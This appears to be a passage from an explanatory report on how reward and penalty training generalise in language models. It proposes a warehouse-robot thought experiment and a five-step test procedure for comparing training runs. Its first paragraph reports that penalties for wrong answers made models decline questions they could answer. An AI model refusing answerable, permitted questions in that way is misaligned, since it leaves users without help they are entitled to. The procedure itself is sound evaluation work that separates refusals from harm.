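No experiment has directly tested the argument, and related results don't settle it. In the text games with keys and hammers, rewards for success taught the model a general rule, which it applied to an obstacle where it had never practised the rule. That fits the idea that aims generalise. But the effect of penalties for wrong answers also generalised, so much that models declined questions they could answer. Avoidance can therefore become very broad, although in that case it spread through shared parameters and involved no planning.

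A direct test could use two warehouse robots that share their floor with a third machine that often knocks boxes over. One robot would earn rewards for moving boxes out of the machine's way, and the other would receive penalties only for knocking boxes over itself. Once both delivered parcels equally well, the designer would move them to a new building and count the damaged boxes, including those damaged as an indirect result of the robots' plans.

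### A short test procedure

1. Train a control run that differs in one respect. To test the effect of failures, calculate the advantages from all attempts and set those of the failures to zero, as Mu and colleagues did. Keep the starting model, problems and number of attempts the same, and repeat both runs with several random seeds.
2. Try several learning rates for each method. In one chemistry experiment by Joshi and colleagues, choosing the settings with the best new-task score gained 2.2 points there but lost 7.1 more points on old skills. They suggest maximising the sum of the two changes, or taking the largest gain that keeps the loss below a fixed limit, such as two points.
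3. Measure old skills against the starting model, and compare the two runs at similar scores on the new task. Three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, led Joshi and colleagues to the same settings as their full set of nine. At least one test should require free-form answers, because those suffered most. Training loss and the size of parameter changes gave no useful warning.
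4. Measure pass@1 and pass@k on problems that neither run has seen, preferably ones published after the starting model's training data. Include harder versions, and compare both runs with the starting model.
5. For new situations, change one thing at a time: add distracting examples, make the usual method fail, or offer a way to avoid the task. Write down the desired behaviour beforehand. Count harmful acts and refusals separately, so that an agent that does nothing doesn't pass as a safe one.
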